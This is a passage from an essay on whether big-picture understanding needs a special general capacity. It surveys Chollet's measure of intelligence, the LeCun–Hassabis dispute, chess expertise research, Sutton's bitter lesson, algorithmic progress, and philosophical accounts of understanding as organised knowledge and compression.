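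Suppose you forgot everything about noughts and crosses, were told the rules, and had an hour to think before playing a machine that moves at random. You would soon work out that the centre square is valuable, and you would probably win. Ruthenis took the mark of general intelligence to be this ability to plan with a new idea at once, without first learning by trial and error what to do with it. The language models of 2023, by contrast, seemed to Ruthenis to have a huge stock of ready-made procedures with blanks to fill in. A model that reads that "vulpnftj" equals −1 can add 3 to it and get 2, even though it has never seen the word, because it already has a procedure for variables.

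In the comments, cfoster0 accepted that there might be a threshold but thought that it was very low and that computers had passed it decades ago. Extremely simple devices can be Turing-complete without being clever, and most of the later progress came from better programs and more memory. Other animals also remember, experiment and plan, so cfoster0 similarly attributed human success to language and culture, which let people accumulate useful concepts over many generations. Ruthenis replied that language would be useless to a creature that could not plan with the concepts it learned from others. Another commenter tried to apply the all-or-nothing idea to real minds and kept switching between doubting that humans qualified and thinking that most animals did too.

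Ruthenis admitted that it would be hard to tell a weak general intelligence from a very rich set of skills, because either might cope with a new game. That makes the theory hard to test, but Ruthenis drew one clear implication from it, that a system without the general mechanism would contribute no truly new results. Ruthenis cited the lack of scientific breakthroughs by language models as evidence that they didn't have the mechanism. AI systems have since proved famous theorems. Either they have the mechanism, and it no longer separates people from machines, or specialised machinery can do what Ruthenis thought it could not.

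### Skill and the efficiency of learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, also distinguished general intelligence from skill, but held that it comes in degrees. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined it as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks, relative to priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Priors are what a system knows before it starts on a task, and experience is the practice or data it then receives. Generalisation difficulty reflects how far the situations in the final test differ from those the system has already met. Leaving out some weights, each task contributes to a system's intelligence in proportion to

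(skill reached × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

and the overall score is the average across tasks.

Two programs could start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new board game, one after 50 games and the other after 50 million. They would be equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the first would be far more intelligent. If it turned out that its designers had given it a table of good openings, this prior knowledge would explain part of its success and its intelligence score would fall.

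Chollet measured intelligence this way because developers can give a program any amount of skill with enough built-in knowledge or data. A program that looks up the most similar situation on record and repeats the move that worked could master any video game if the record were large enough, but it would be no better at anything else. OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

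This also helps answer the complaint that critics stop counting an activity as thought once a machine can do it. People who play chess well had to learn it, using abilities that would let them learn many other things. Their skill is therefore evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, while Deep Blue's skill is better evidence of its engineers' intelligence.

More training on a task can increase a system's skill without making it better at learning. So skill and intelligence, as Chollet defines them, differ in kind, even though a system can have more or less of either. But Chollet thought that people's general ability has limits, and he compared human intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, but no amount of fitness would equip anyone for the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a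 map, but much worse at finding the longest one.

Chollet's measure captures something important about breadth, and he designed a set of puzzles called ARC to test for it. The measure is less informative about whether someone has an overview of a subject. A historian who took forty years to see how the parts of medieval Europe fitted together understands them as well as one who took ten.

### Are people general at all?

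In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI argued publicly over whether human intelligence is general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported that LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, had said on a podcast that the concept "makes absolutely no sense". He argued that people use it to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. As one example, he said "we suck" at chess because we don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves as a computer does.

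Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but he held that brains are general "in the Turing Machine sense", meaning that a system built like a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thought the same was true of the large models that AI companies train. He was also more impressed than LeCun by human chess. Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, but Hassabis found it amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could play so well, and that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

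LeCun and three co-authors replied at length in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They denied that people are general even in Hassabis's sense. They argued that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people. Because a program that plays much better is not particularly hard to write, they concluded that chess is not very difficult in itself and that people are bad at it. Even if brains are roughly Turing-complete, which they doubted, we have limited memory, time and attention, and can represent only an "infinitesimal fraction" of all possible functions. On their view, we feel general because we cannot see what we are missing.

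Goldfeder and colleagues proposed that AI researchers give up the goal of artificial general intelligence and aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". A system would have this if it could learn to outdo people at anything they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that are beyond them. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they refuse to call such a system general and see no reason to use human performance as the standard. They expect specialized systems to get the best results, and think that the AI that predicts protein structures should be a different one from the AI that folds laundry.

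Much of what the two sides said could be true together. A brain might be able to learn anything with unlimited time and still be bad at nearly everything when it has only an afternoon. The example of Carlsen shows that people are slow and have small memories, as LeCun himself said, but it does not show that Carlsen fails to understand chess. He could certainly explain why a bishop on a black square will never reach a white one, which Deep Blue could not do. Hassabis was right that inventing chess, science and the 747 is amazing, but these achievements, like Fodor's examples from science, belong to large communities rather than to one brain.

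The "infinitesimal fraction" is less damaging than it sounds. If every problem consists of ten yes-or-no facts and requires a yes-or-no answer, there are 1,024 possible combinations of facts. A rule has to give an answer for each one, so there are 2<sup>1024</sup> possible rules, a number with 309 digits. Nobody could learn more than a tiny fraction of them, but almost all of them have no pattern. Fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than ten binary digits shorter than the complete list of 1,024 answers. A rule without a pattern offers nothing to understand beyond the list itself, so being unable to grasp most rules is hardly a failure of understanding.

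### What the no-free-lunch theorem shows

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, any two search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem is given equal weight. A method that does better than chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others.

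An example of prediction shows why. Suppose you have seen the digits 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and have to guess whether the next is 0 or 1. If the two possible seven-digit sequences are equally likely, someone who expects the pattern to continue will be right half the time, and so will someone who bets against it. Past success is no guide when every possible continuation is equally likely.

The theorem does show that a system cannot learn without making assumptions about what it is learning, so no method can beat every other method on every conceivable problem. But we do not meet all conceivable problems equally often. Chollet points out that our universe, with its particular laws of physics, is itself a specialised environment. In such an environment it helps to assume that patterns usually continue, that similar things tend to behave alike and that causes come before their effects. These assumptions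 are broad, since they help in chess, botany and criminal trials, yet they are enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion.

The theorem also does not show that a generalist must lose to a specialist. Goldfeder and colleagues need a separate argument for that, which they base on limited resources. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. This argument would be decisive if the tasks had nothing in common. But when tasks share structure, what a system learns for one can help with another, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks at once can improve performance. How much the subjects people study have in common is an empirical question, which a theorem about all possible problems cannot settle.

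### Universality in principle and understanding in practice

A system can be universal in Hassabis's sense and still understand very little. The man in Searle's room can follow any rule book, so with enough time and paper he could carry out any computation, yet he does not understand Chinese. A patient person could work through Deep Blue's search by hand and still have no idea why the winning move was good. Hassabis spoke of learning, but even Chollet's lookup program can learn any video game if it has unlimited data. Pinker called Turing-equivalence a "red herring" in the debate with Fodor, because a Turing machine can compute countless functions that nobody would ever have a reason to compute. The important questions in practice are which functions a mind learns and how much time and experience it needs to learn them.

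Deutsch's universality is more relevant because it is the capacity to create explanations, not merely to carry out procedures. If Deutsch is right, anyone with this capacity can come to understand any subject, given enough time, memory and interest. But a person who could learn quantum theory may not understand it now. Someone who loses to a specialist and claims to see the big picture is claiming to understand something already, and being able to learn it later does not support that claim. The capacity also gives the loser no advantage, since the specialist, as a person, has it too. A machine opponent would also have it if current AI models can create explanations.

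## The view that it is all knowledge, computing power and programs

On the third position, a mind's knowledge, computing power and programs would explain both its understanding of the big picture and its ability to acquire that understanding, so there is no need to posit a special capacity.

### Knowledge

Chess masters do not seem to win by thinking harder. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared them with weaker players and found that masters did not look much further ahead. They considered about as many moves as weaker players did, perhaps fewer, but the moves they considered were better. Weaker players spent a lot of their time on the consequences of bad moves.

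De Groot did find that chess masters remembered positions much better than weaker players. Masters who saw a position from a real game for five seconds could set up nearly all of it on an empty board. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. With about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed 16 correctly on average, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When they scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

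So the master did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that everyone can hold only about five items in mind at once, but that for a master one item can be a "chunk", a familiar group of four or five pieces such as a castled king with the pawns in front of it. The usual estimate is that a master has learned some 50,000 chunks, though critics have disputed the number. The master was not just remembering famous games, either. In a further test, the master recognised four of nine positions but recalled those four hardly better than the rest.

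Chase and Simon tested only three players, and their result for random boards turned out to be slightly wrong. Gobet and Simon (1996) collected 13 experiments in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* and found that the strongest players recalled random boards better than the weakest in all of them except Chase and Simon's. The advantage was small, about one extra piece for every 400 rating points, compared with about five extra pieces on positions from games.

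This correction helps the theory, because a random board will contain a few familiar groups by chance, and someone who knows more groups will spot more of them. Gobet and Simon found the same effect in a computer simulation that had learned chunks from real games. The effect is harder to explain if masters remember a position mainly through a high-level description, such as the name of the opening, because a random board has no high-level structure to describe. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* describes a later analysis of 45 studies, in which experts in music, programming and other fields also kept some advantage on scrambled material.

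Chess masters often say that they just see the right move. On this view they are right, and what they describe is recognition built up over years of practice. But a player can remember where the pieces stand without knowing what to do with them. Better evidence that stored patterns can produce strong play comes from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, in which Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to choose moves without looking ahead. It reached a rating of 2895 against humans in fast games on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster strength. It did not match Stockfish, the search program whose judgments it had learned to imitate. The network's knowledge came largely from searches Stockfish had already done, so computing power had been turned into knowledge.

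Chess is one subject with fixed rules, so it may not show what breadth needs. Minsky thought that breadth mostly needed more knowledge, of more kinds. In *Uncommon Sense*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, he pointed out that computers mastered some adult skills before children's skills. A program solved hard problems in logic in 1956 and another solved college calculus problems in 1961, but no robot could stack children's blocks into a simple tower until the 1970s. Neither early program contained more than a hundred or so facts, and most of them were alike. A child playing with blocks has to know about shape, colour, support, balance and time, and keep track of what they are doing.

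Minsky argued that each kind of knowledge needs its own form of representation and its own skills for using it. A lawyer who has learned these for law can add new cases with little effort. Someone who wants to know a little law, a little medicine and a little architecture has to do this initial learning for each field, as if learning several languages. People also use many kinds of knowledge, without noticing, to understand everyday stories. In *Commonsense Knowledge and Reasoning*, from a later book, Minsky considered a story about a man named Joe who calls a doctor for his daughter. To follow it, you have to know that people care more about their own daughters than about other people's, that doctors are expensive, and that Joe will probably give up other spending to pay.

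If Minsky was right, a person with broad understanding has more kinds of knowledge than a specialist, but no faculty that the specialist lacks. Language models fit this account fairly well, since they became good at following such stories after training on enormous amounts of text about nearly everything. But Minsky also wrote that varied knowledge requires "more complicated management systems", and that no knowledge is useful without effective ways to apply it.

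### Computing power

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a computer scientist known for work on learning by trial and error, argued that researchers had overrated the knowledge they could put into machines themselves. He found the same pattern repeated over 70 years of AI. Researchers build in what they know about a subject, which helps at first, but progress then levels off and a more general method that can use more computation overtakes theirs. In chess, the method that beat Kasparov relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same pattern appeared in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and cylinders.

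Sutton singled out search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computation grows. He advised building in only the methods machines need to find knowledge for themselves, because the world is too complicated for anyone to write down. "We want AI agents that can discover like we can", he wrote, rather than agents that contain what we have discovered.

Language models have been the most impressive confirmation of this view since then. Their designers did not write out theories of grammar, law or medicine for them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes such models, says that AI developers use a variety of techniques, but that these mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Chess also still fits this view. According to *How Reasoning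 Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), the chess program Stockfish was rated 3652 in April 2026 and Leela Chess Zero 3444. Stockfish still depends on search, and Leela combines search with what it learned by playing against itself.

Raw computing power alone does not explain the recent improvement in AI models. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that most of the company's 2026 models had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in training. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, but he also said that computation remained an important foundation for AI research.

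Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a gain of about six times a year, meaning that training a model of the same ability takes about a sixth as much computation as it did the year before. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025, compared with an earlier estimate of three times a year for 2012 to 2023. By any of these estimates, a model's ability depends heavily on how its developers use their computers as well as on how many they have.

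The two contributions are also hard to separate, because many better algorithms help only when there is a lot of computation to use them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new design makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient, but a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found the same pattern in real innovations. Extrapolating from their results, they attributed 88% of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as training runs grow. These were the switch to the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from.

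This might mean that better algorithms would soon stop helping if computation stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme model in which that happens, but also offers another explanation of the evidence. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected their training runs to be large. If the supply of computers had been fixed, they might have found ways to make better use of small training runs.

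Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the prediction error of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's code has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. This doesn't settle the matter, because more computation or better algorithms could produce this acceleration. Kaplan (2026) also points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this error does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

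Sutton's lesson has therefore held up well as advice about which methods to choose, but much less well as a claim that only the amount of computation matters, because search and learning are themselves programs.

### Programs

In his theory of the society of mind, Minsky tried to show how programs with no understanding could together form a mind that understands. In his main example, a child's mind contains an agent called Builder, which makes towers out of blocks. Builder only switches on other agents, which begin a tower, add a block or check whether the tower is high enough. The agent that adds a block switches on others that find a block, grasp it and put it down, and none of these agents understands what a tower is. Minsky thought that every mental ability could be broken down into agents too simple to count as intelligent, and that intelligence comes from the way they work together.

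The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby gave an evolutionary argument for a similar picture, which philosophers call massive modularity. Unlike Fodor, they thought that much of reasoning consists of modules too. They argued that our ancestors had to choose food, find mates and avoid being cheated, and that a rule that works for one of these problems is useless for the others. A mind with only general rules would have to consider too many possibilities and would be slow to find the useful ones.

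Cosmides and Tooby's best-known evidence comes from a puzzle about four cards. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. To check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back, you must turn over E and 7, but most people get this wrong. In another version, each card describes a customer in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other, and the visible sides show beer, cola, 25 and 16. To check that nobody under 18 is drinking beer, you must turn over "beer" and "16", and most people see this at once. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that people have a special mechanism for catching cheats. Critics replied that the two puzzles are not alike, since the first rule describes the cards and the second limits what people are allowed to do. People may just find it easier to look for violations of the second kind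 of rule.

Even if the conclusion is right, nobody can have inherited a module for calculus or contract law. Carruthers, who defends massive modularity, has to explain new abilities as the product of modules working together. His modules are also much less isolated than Fodor's. They have their own jobs and use only a little information at a time, but they can pass their results to other modules.

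The philosopher Daniel Dennett drew the most general conclusion, under the slogan "competence without comprehension". Termites build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan. Before electronic computers, people who did arithmetic for a living had to understand something about numbers, but Turing showed that a machine could do the same sums without understanding anything. Dennett thought that competence usually comes first and produces comprehension, although we are used to thinking the opposite. He also thought that comprehension consists of many competences, so it comes in degrees.

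Dennett has a better argument than the termites, which don't show that enough competence amounts to comprehension. The argument starts from how we tell whether someone understands something. We ask the person to explain it, apply it to a new case, notice a mistake in it or say what would happen if something changed. Each of these is a skill, and someone who denies that together they amount to understanding something has to say what else understanding requires.

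### A doctor's overview of a patient

Suppose a woman of 78 comes to hospital after a fall. Her hip is bruised, she is confused about what day it is, and a blood test shows that her sodium is low. Two weeks ago she started a new tablet for high blood pressure. A doctor with an overview of the case will suspect that the tablet lowered her sodium, and that the low sodium made her confused and unsteady, causing her fall. A doctor who lacks that overview may treat the hip, prescribe a sedative for the confusion and leave her on the tablet.

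The good doctor's overview breaks down easily into narrower skills. The doctor has to find out from the family whether the confusion is new, read the blood test, remember which tablets lower sodium, and know what low sodium does to people. The doctor also has to put the events in order and ask whether one cause could explain them better than three separate causes. A student could practise each of these skills, and an examiner could mark each one separately.

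If we divided the skills among three specialists who never spoke to each other, though, nobody would have the overview. One would know about the hip, another about the confusion and a third about the tablet. So besides having the individual skills, the doctor has to connect their results and choose the few skills relevant to this patient from thousands.

The woman may want to go home that night to look after her husband, even if it is safer for her to stay. Finding out what she wants and estimating the risk are both skills, but deciding how much risk is worth taking also depends on values, which none of the other competences supplies. More medical knowledge would not produce those values, but a program could contain them, so this does not show that programs are insufficient. Searle would say that running a program also does not supply the meaning of the word "sodium".

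### What selects and combines

The second leftover is the basis of the main objection to this approach. If a mind consists of many narrow competences, something has to choose which of them to use and combine their results. That chooser would apparently have to understand the whole situation, which is the general capacity the theory was supposed to explain. Fodor made this objection to Cosmides and Tooby. A mechanism for catching cheats has to work on social exchanges, so something must first recognise that a situation is a social exchange. If another module does this, something must decide what to send to that module, and so on, until we reach a mechanism that takes everything as input.

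Carruthers suggested that people combine information from separate modules largely through language, since a sentence can bring that information together. Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues seemed to find support for this in an experiment in a rectangular room with one coloured wall. They hid an object in a corner and then disoriented people. Young children searched using the shape of the room but ignored the colour, whereas adults used both. Adults who had to repeat a stream of speech during the task behaved more like the children. But Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe later found that adults given clearer instructions could combine shape and colour even while repeating speech. Language may therefore help people combine information, but it does not seem to be the only way they can do it.

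A more general reply is that selection is itself a skill, which a system can learn like any other. New doctors learn when to ask about recent tablets from cases in which the tablets turned out to matter, and eventually the question occurs to them without deliberation. Similarly, when a chess master looks at the board, the right chunks come to mind without a separate faculty searching through all 50,000 to pick them.

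Engineers have built selectors of this kind. The design in Davidson's example, called a mixture of experts, contains many small networks along with a router, which scores them for each piece of text and sends the text to the few with the highest scores. The router is a very simple device. Nobody tells it which network is good at what, and it improves during training through the same corrections that improve the rest of the model. (The small networks do not usually correspond to subjects such as law or medicine.)

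This reply does not lead to a regress of its own, because the router scores every input by the same fixed procedure and so does not need another selector, at least as clever, to direct it. Learning does not restart the regress either, since a training rule can adjust the router even though the rule contains no information about law or medicine. Dennett made the same point about the mind in general, arguing that it is harmless to explain a clever agent by a committee of less clever ones, as long as the members get more stupid at each step and the last are so stupid that a machine could replace them.

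The regress does stop, but training a selector requires a standard of success that comes from outside it. Engineers supply that standard for a model, and evolution and other people supply much of it for us. A selector that has learned from past cases may also choose badly in a new one. Dreyfus's bettor had to see that a jockey's quarrel mattered, though it was on nobody's list of relevant facts. Some habits of selection, such as asking what has changed recently, apply very widely, and even a doctor who has never heard of a particular tablet can ask that question. Only evidence can show whether such habits are enough for really unfamiliar situations.

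It also matters whether the system only selects from a fixed stock of skills or can make new ones when the old ones fail. A system that can make new skills across most subjects has a general capacity in any ordinary sense, even if all its parts are simple. So the selection objection is a good objection to the idea that a mind is just a collection of separate skills, but not to the claim that knowledge, computing power and programs are enough, because a mechanism that selects or makes skills is also a program.

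### Enough of the right things, or just more

If knowledge, computing power and programs are sufficient, then some arrangement of them would produce big-picture understanding. The claim that only their amount matters is much stronger, because it implies that a system with more of each would always understand more. Much of the evidence for the first claim counts against the second. Chase and Simon's random boards had as many pieces as the real ones, but the chess master could remember little of them. A better algorithm gets more out of the same computation. The three specialists together know as much as the good doctor, but they lack the doctor's understanding of the whole case.

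On a computer a thousand times faster, Deep Blue's program would have played better chess but still could not have answered Davis's question about the bishop. The missing ability was therefore different in kind from more search, but not from what programs in general can do, since today's language models answer the question easily.

People who lose to a specialist can therefore accept that minds contain only knowledge, computing power and programs, and still claim that the specialist lacks something that more of the same practice won't provide. But they cannot claim that nothing could provide it.

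## The view that understanding is well-organised knowledge and comes in degrees

According to the fourth position, the three specialists in the hospital example lack an overview of the patient because nobody has connected what each of them knows. Making these connections takes no special faculty, and a person or a machine can make more or fewer of them.

### Grasping connections

Philosophers of understanding often begin with a student who has memorised a textbook but understands very little of it. The student knows many facts, so understanding must be more than knowing many facts. Jonathan Kvanvig, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), says that what matters is how someone "combines pieces of information into a unified body".

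Stephen Grimm tries to explain how pieces of knowledge combine into understanding. He compares understanding to having a map of what depends on what, and calls the map mobile because changing one part changes others. Someone with such a map of an engine can work out that a stuck thermostat will stop the coolant circulating and make the engine overheat. Catherine Elgin and others add that people with this kind of grasp can do things that those who know only isolated facts cannot. For example, a good mechanic can make sense of an unfamiliar engine.

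Alison Hills makes a similar point about reasons. You might take a friend's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, yet have little idea how the two claims are related. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* lists six abilities that Hills thinks you need to understand why something is true, including following someone else's explanation, giving it in your own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case.

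Some philosophers think these abilities are ordinary. Kareem Khalifa calls them "especially unspecial", since scientists use them whenever they test one explanation against another. Emily Sullivan points out that even knowing that a traffic light is red takes an ability, because you have to be able to change your mind when the light changes. If they are right, understanding develops from ordinary knowledge without any new capacity.

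Kelp (2017), in *Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding*, explains how understanding can come in degrees. Understanding something perfectly would mean knowing everything about it and how it all fits together, and people understand it better the closer they come to that. They can fall short in breadth or in depth. How close they have to come before we say they understand it depends on our purpose. A primary school teacher may say that an eight-year-old understands human evolution, but a committee choosing a professor of biology would not.

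Kvanvig and Kelp disagree about whether the connected beliefs have to be knowledge. Kvanvig imagines someone whose dyslexia miraculously turns a history book full of errors into a set of true beliefs, and he thinks this reader could understand the history. Kelp imagines a sect founder who makes up a biological theory and happens to arrive at exactly the beliefs of a careful biologist, and he thinks the biologist understands more. The dispute matters less for comparing understanding with competence, since the founder and the biologist would make the same predictions from the same beliefs.

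People are also poor judges of their own understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that they often think they know how a helicopter gets off the ground or how the pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly wrong. Someone's feeling that they understand the big picture is therefore weak evidence that they do.

### Understanding as a sign of robust competence

If understanding shows itself in abilities, it may seem simplest to say that understanding consists of those abilities. Robert Brandom holds that a student of mathematics should practise the moves until he has mastered them, rather than wait for an inner light to go on. Philipp Koralus says that competence is what matters in the notion of understanding.

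Queloz and Beckmann (2026) reject this view in *Why We Care About Understanding*. They think understanding a domain means having a mental model of it that is good enough to support predictions. They distinguish competence, which is a matter of what people succeed in doing, from understanding, which is a matter of how their minds are organised and explains why some competence is robust.

Suppose two students get full marks in every exam, but one of them memorised the answers to past papers. Only the other student will cope when the questions change, but their marks don't show this. Anyone choosing a doctor or a pilot faces the same problem, because past performance is laborious to check and usually covers only routine conditions. It is quicker to ask for an explanation, or to ask what would happen if something were different. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that this is why people have a concept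 of understanding. Under their "Proxy Hypothesis", the concept is an efficient stand-in for robust competence, which helps people decide whom to trust and learn from.

A good track record can be misleading. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports that BERT, an early language model, did almost as well as people on a test that asked which of two statements fitted an argument. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" helped give away the answers. When they removed these clues from the test, BERT did no better than chance.

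Comparing the two students shows that understanding differs from past success, but not that it differs from robust competence, because the students also differ in how robust their competence is. Brandom could say that the student who memorised the answers had never mastered the subject.

Queloz and Beckmann's better argument is that robust competence can come from other sources. Achilles wins his battles mainly through strength, speed and reflexes, not through a model of combat. Ned Block's imaginary machine is a more extreme case. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe it as imitating intelligence with a massive table of inputs and outputs. If the table covered every possible question, the machine would never fail, but it would have no model of anything.

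This answers Dennett's argument that understanding is nothing more than the skills we use to test for it. On Queloz and Beckmann's view, the organisation of a person's knowledge produces those skills. We can't observe this organisation directly in another person, so we still have to rely on the skills as signs of it. Another sign they mention is that the person's mistakes follow a pattern. They admit that these signs are fallible, and claim only that humans, at least, would find it hard to show all of them consistently without a model.

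### Brahe, Kepler and Newton

Queloz and Beckmann illustrate degrees of understanding with the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe spent two decades recording the positions of the planets more precisely than anyone before him, but he did not find the pattern behind them. Johannes Kepler found it and stated it in three laws: each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, a line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and planets farther from the Sun take longer to complete an orbit. Given a few observations of Venus, Kepler could work out where it would be on later days, but he could not explain why planets move this way. Isaac Newton explained it with his laws of motion and gravitation, which also apply to moons, comets, tides and falling objects.

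On this account, understanding is deeper if the model is simpler, predicts more accurately or covers more. The model doesn't have to be perfect. Elgin points out that Copernicus was wrong to think the Earth's orbit was a circle, an idea central to his theory, but still understood the planets better than Ptolemy had. An eight-year-old who thinks that people descended from apes, rather than from an ancestor they share with apes, has also grasped something about evolution.

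But the steps between these degrees were not all of the same kind. Another twenty years of observations would have made Brahe's catalogue longer, but someone still had to look for a pattern and find it to get Kepler's laws. So laws differ in kind from observations, although a program can look for patterns too. The claim that understanding comes in degrees is therefore more convincing as a way to compare finished models than as a description of how people arrive at them.

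### How much a model saves

Kepler's laws also made Brahe's records much shorter to write down. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin went so far as to say that "comprehension is compression". Queloz and Beckmann think that understanding makes compression possible but is not the same thing. They use a standard test for whether a model M compresses some data D:

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

L is length in bits, where one bit can record the answer to a yes-or-no question. L(M) is the length of the model, L(D|M) is the length of what you must add to the model to recover the data exactly, and L(D) is the length of the data without the model.

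For example, a weather station that records whether each hour is rainy or dry needs 24 bits a day. Suppose every day has exactly one band of rain, which lasts six hours and ends by midnight. The band can start at any of 19 times, from midnight to 6 p.m. If all are equally likely, recording the starting time takes about 4.25 bits, because 2 to the power of 4.25 is about 19. Suppose too that writing down the rule for this pattern takes 50 bits. After two days, the rule and the two starting times take up 58.5 bits, which is more than the 48 bits of the full record. After three days they take up about 63 bits, which is less than the full record's 72. After a year the totals are about 1,600 and 8,760 bits.

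The 4.25 bits measure how surprising each day's weather still is to someone who knows the rule. An event with probability P takes −log<sub>2</sub> P bits to record, which is zero if the event is certain and grows as it becomes less likely. A model that predicts the weather better therefore leaves fewer bits to record. If the rule failed on one day in ten, at random, the station would have to mark the exceptions and record them hour by hour. It would then need about 6.7 bits a day on average, still far fewer than 24.

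The purpose of a model, though, is to predict future data. A rule with a special clause for every odd day last month might fit that month perfectly and be useless next month. Queloz and Beckmann therefore say that we should minimise L(D|M) + λL(M), where D now stands for future data and λ is the weight we give to simplicity. A physicist looking for a law may set λ high, while an ethnographer interested in the details of one culture may set it low. In practice people have to use past data instead, and preferring simple models makes them less likely to mistake an accident for a pattern.

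This test helps explain what is wrong with Block's machine. The machine's table lists the answers, so it is at least as long as the data.

But passing the test is not enough for understanding. A stenographer could make Brahe's catalogue far shorter by copying it in shorthand, without having any better idea of where Venus would be next week. The shorthand exploits real patterns, but they are patterns in the way Brahe wrote, whereas Kepler's laws exploit patterns in the way planets move. So we have to ask what a model is a model of, as well as how much it compresses.

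A shorter model can also require longer statements. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and "if" in terms of a single symbol, ↑, which means "not both". This makes the list of symbols as short as possible, but "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and ordinary reasoning becomes very hard to follow. Someone who wants to understand logic itself still learns something important from the fact that one symbol is enough.

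### Why people prefer simple principles

Human memory is limited, so people need models that fit into it. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this only partly explains why people value a few principles that a teacher can explain in one sitting, and that the rest of the explanation is social. An expert who wants to be trusted has to show understanding quickly, and a teacher has to pass it on through conversation. Both tasks are much easier if the expert's model rests on a few clear principles.

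If nobody expects a system to explain itself and its developers train it only to predict, Queloz and Beckmann expect it to acquire "opaque understanding", which is accurate but too complicated for anyone to follow. They put many neural networks and large climate models in this category. Historians, by contrast, have fairly simple ideas about what causes wars and brings down empires, but these ideas predict little.

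In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) also think that human intelligence consists of doing more with less. A calculator contains many efficient methods but cannot adapt any of them to a new kind of problem. Physicists, by contrast, have extended the inverse-square law, under which doubling the distance cuts an effect to a quarter, from gravity to electricity and sound. The paper also describes an experiment in which monkeys and people learned two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols. Both could learn by trial and error which set applied, and similar patterns of activity developed in their brains. But people who received spoken instructions could produce the pattern of brain activity within minutes.

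A clear explanation does not always produce understanding. If you are late and tell me there was traffic, I understand why at once, but a teacher can explain diabetes clearly to a class that still fails to see how it works.

The social explanation is plausible, but it is unclear how much it explains. A thinker who never spoke to anyone would also have reason to prefer simple models, because they are easier to use and make the thinker less likely to mistake accidents for patterns. Some understanding is also hard to put into words, such as a wise judge's sense of a case or a chess grandmaster's sense of a position. Queloz and Beckmann reply that these people have models too, only less explicit ones. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because it is not very clear how a grandmaster's trained eye differs from a fighter's trained reflexes.

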